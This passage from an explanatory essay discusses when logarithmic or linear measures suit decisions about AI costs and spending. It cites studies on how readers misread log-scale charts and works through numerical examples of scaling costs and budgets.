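A company that pays for AI faces the same problem. Suppose it runs a million hard tasks a year at $1 each and a million easy ones at 1 cent each. One improvement cuts the price of the hard tasks by 20%, and another cuts the price of the easy tasks tenfold. The second is ten times as large in OOMs (1.0 versus 0.097), but the first saves $200,000 a year and the second saves $9,000.

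The answer changes if the budget is fixed instead of the number of tasks. If a company will spend $10,000 on easy tasks, the tenfold price cut increases the number it can run from one million to ten million, so tasks per dollar is the useful linear measure. The choice between cost per unit and units per dollar therefore depends on which quantity will stay the same. When neither will, the only safe method is to work out the new quantity and the new price and multiply them.

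### What readers misread on logarithmic charts

Semi-log charts make constant growth easy to recognize, but many readers get the amounts wrong. In *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation*, Menge and colleagues (2018) surveyed members of the Ecological Society of America, randomly assigning each person graphs with either two linear axes or two logarithmic ones. On an overall measure, 93% interpreted the linear graphs correctly, compared with 56% for the logarithmic graphs. The respondents were mostly scientists in a field whose journals regularly print such graphs. Charts with two logarithmic axes are harder to read than semi-log charts, though, so the gap may be smaller for charts of hardware costs and AI capabilities.

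Charts of COVID-19 deaths gave a similar result with the general public. In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed Americans the same figures on either a linear or a logarithmic scale and asked in which of two weeks deaths had increased more. About 84% of those who saw the linear chart answered correctly, compared with 41% of those who saw the logarithmic one. On a logarithmic scale, a curve can flatten even as the number of deaths added each week grows, and many readers evidently mistook the flatter stretch for a smaller increase.

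It is less certain whether the scale also changes opinions. Romano and colleagues found some effects on attitudes and policy preferences, but a Canadian experiment by Sevi and colleagues found no effect on support for confinement (*Logarithmic Versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support for Confinement*, 2020).

A logarithmic scale helps people extrapolate exponential trends. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to continue trends in scatterplots. The experiment varied the trend (linear or exponential), the vertical scale, the noise in the data, and whether people pointed to their answer or gave a number. People had little difficulty with linear trends. They underestimated noisy exponential trends, but less so on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth appears as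 a straight line.

These results are consistent because the tasks differ. Readers have to compare amounts to tell which week had more deaths, but growth rates to tell where the trend is going, and a logarithmic axis shows only the rates directly. A writer who wants readers to make both comparisons can print both charts, or label the logarithmic one with the actual values and state the latest yearly increase in ordinary units.

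### Totals that a logarithmic scale hides

On a logarithmic axis, the step from $1 million to $10 million looks the same as the step from $1 billion to $10 billion, but the second requires a thousand times as much additional money from investors.

A fit that is equally good everywhere on a semi-log chart can be wrong by more dollars each year as costs grow. An error of 0.1 OOMs is about 26% at every level. That is $260,000 for a training run that costs $1 million, which few forecasters would worry about, but $2.6 billion for one that costs $10 billion.

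Sums over time are also hard to see. If a quantity has been growing by a factor g each year for a long time, the latest year's share of everything so far is

1 − 1/g

Spending on training has grown about 3.5× a year. If every year followed that trend, the latest year would account for 71% of all the money ever spent. The computing power of new AI chips has lately grown about 2.5× a year, which would put the latest year's share at 60%. A semi-log chart gives every year the same width and the same rise, so it hides the fact that the latest year outweighs all the earlier ones combined.

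As with money, absolute amounts matter for energy use and physical harm, because a power grid has to supply a certain number of megawatts and a hospital has to find a certain number of beds. At a constant growth rate, the number of patients takes as long to rise from 100 to 1,000 as from 10,000 to 100,000, but a city may be able to cope with the first increase and not the second. A logarithmic chart is better for predicting when the second increase will happen, while a linear chart shows more clearly what will happen then.

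### When the input has the logarithmic axis

Many charts of AI performance have a linear score on the vertical axis and a logarithmic amount of computation or money on the horizontal one. The points often lie close to a straight line. In *Inference Scaling and the Log-x Chart*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) argued that such lines show poor returns rather than the steady ones they seem to show, because each further step in the score requires multiplying the computation or money used.

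Suppose a model's score rises by 10 percentage points with every tenfold increase in spending.

| Cost per task | Score | Extra cost of the last 10 points | Extra cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50% | | |
| $10 | 60% | $9 | $0.90 |
| $100 | 70% | $90 | $9 |
| $1,000 | 80% | $900 | $90 |
| $10,000 | 90% | $9,000 | $900 |

The score rises in a straight line on the chart, but its last ten points cost a thousand times as much as its first ten. On a linear horizontal axis, the score would rise almost vertically and then look nearly flat.

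Ord made a related point about training in *The Scaling Paradox*. In early measurements, language models' prediction error fell roughly in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.05. Halving the error therefore requires increasing computation by a factor of 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million. On a chart with two logarithmic axes, this relationship is a straight line that falls across many orders of magnitude.

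The criticism is correct about cost on a given date, but it matters less for forecasts because the cost of computation is falling exponentially. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given performance falls 5–10× a year, which means it falls tenfold in 12 to 17 months. If that continued, a score that costs $10,000 per task today would cost $10 in three to four and a half years. Equal distances on the logarithmic cost axis would then correspond to roughly equal lengths of time.

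Whether the last ten points are worth $9,000 also depends on what a failure costs, because those points halve the number of failures. Neither axis shows that. The chart should at least give the cost in dollars next to the points, so readers can make the comparison.

### Choosing by ratio or total

The choice between linear and logarithmic measures depends on the decision the measure will inform. If the same percentage change would matter just as much when the quantity is ten times larger, the decision depends on a ratio, and a logarithmic measure is right. If the change would then matter ten times as much, the decision depends on a total, and a linear measure is right.

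| Decision or question | Turns on | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| When will the technology reach a milestone? | Ratio | OOMs a year |
| Has progress sped up? | Ratio | Change in the log growth rate |
| Was a new product ahead of the trend? | Ratio | Years of past progress, with the factor |
| What will a fixed amount of work cost? | Total | Cost per unit |
| How much work will a fixed budget buy? | Total | Units per dollar |
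| Is a better score worth its price? | Total | Extra dollars and failures avoided |
| How much power or hospital capacity will people need? | Total | Megawatts or beds |

Many plans need a logarithmic measure to forecast growth and then a linear one to set a budget. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on AI tasks, the price of a task falls fivefold a year, and the number of tasks grows tenfold. In OOMs, price changes by −0.70 a year and use by +1.00, so spending grows by 0.30, which means it doubles each year. After three years the company will be spending $8 million a year, and its finance department will have to find the extra $7 million however steady the growth is in OOMs.
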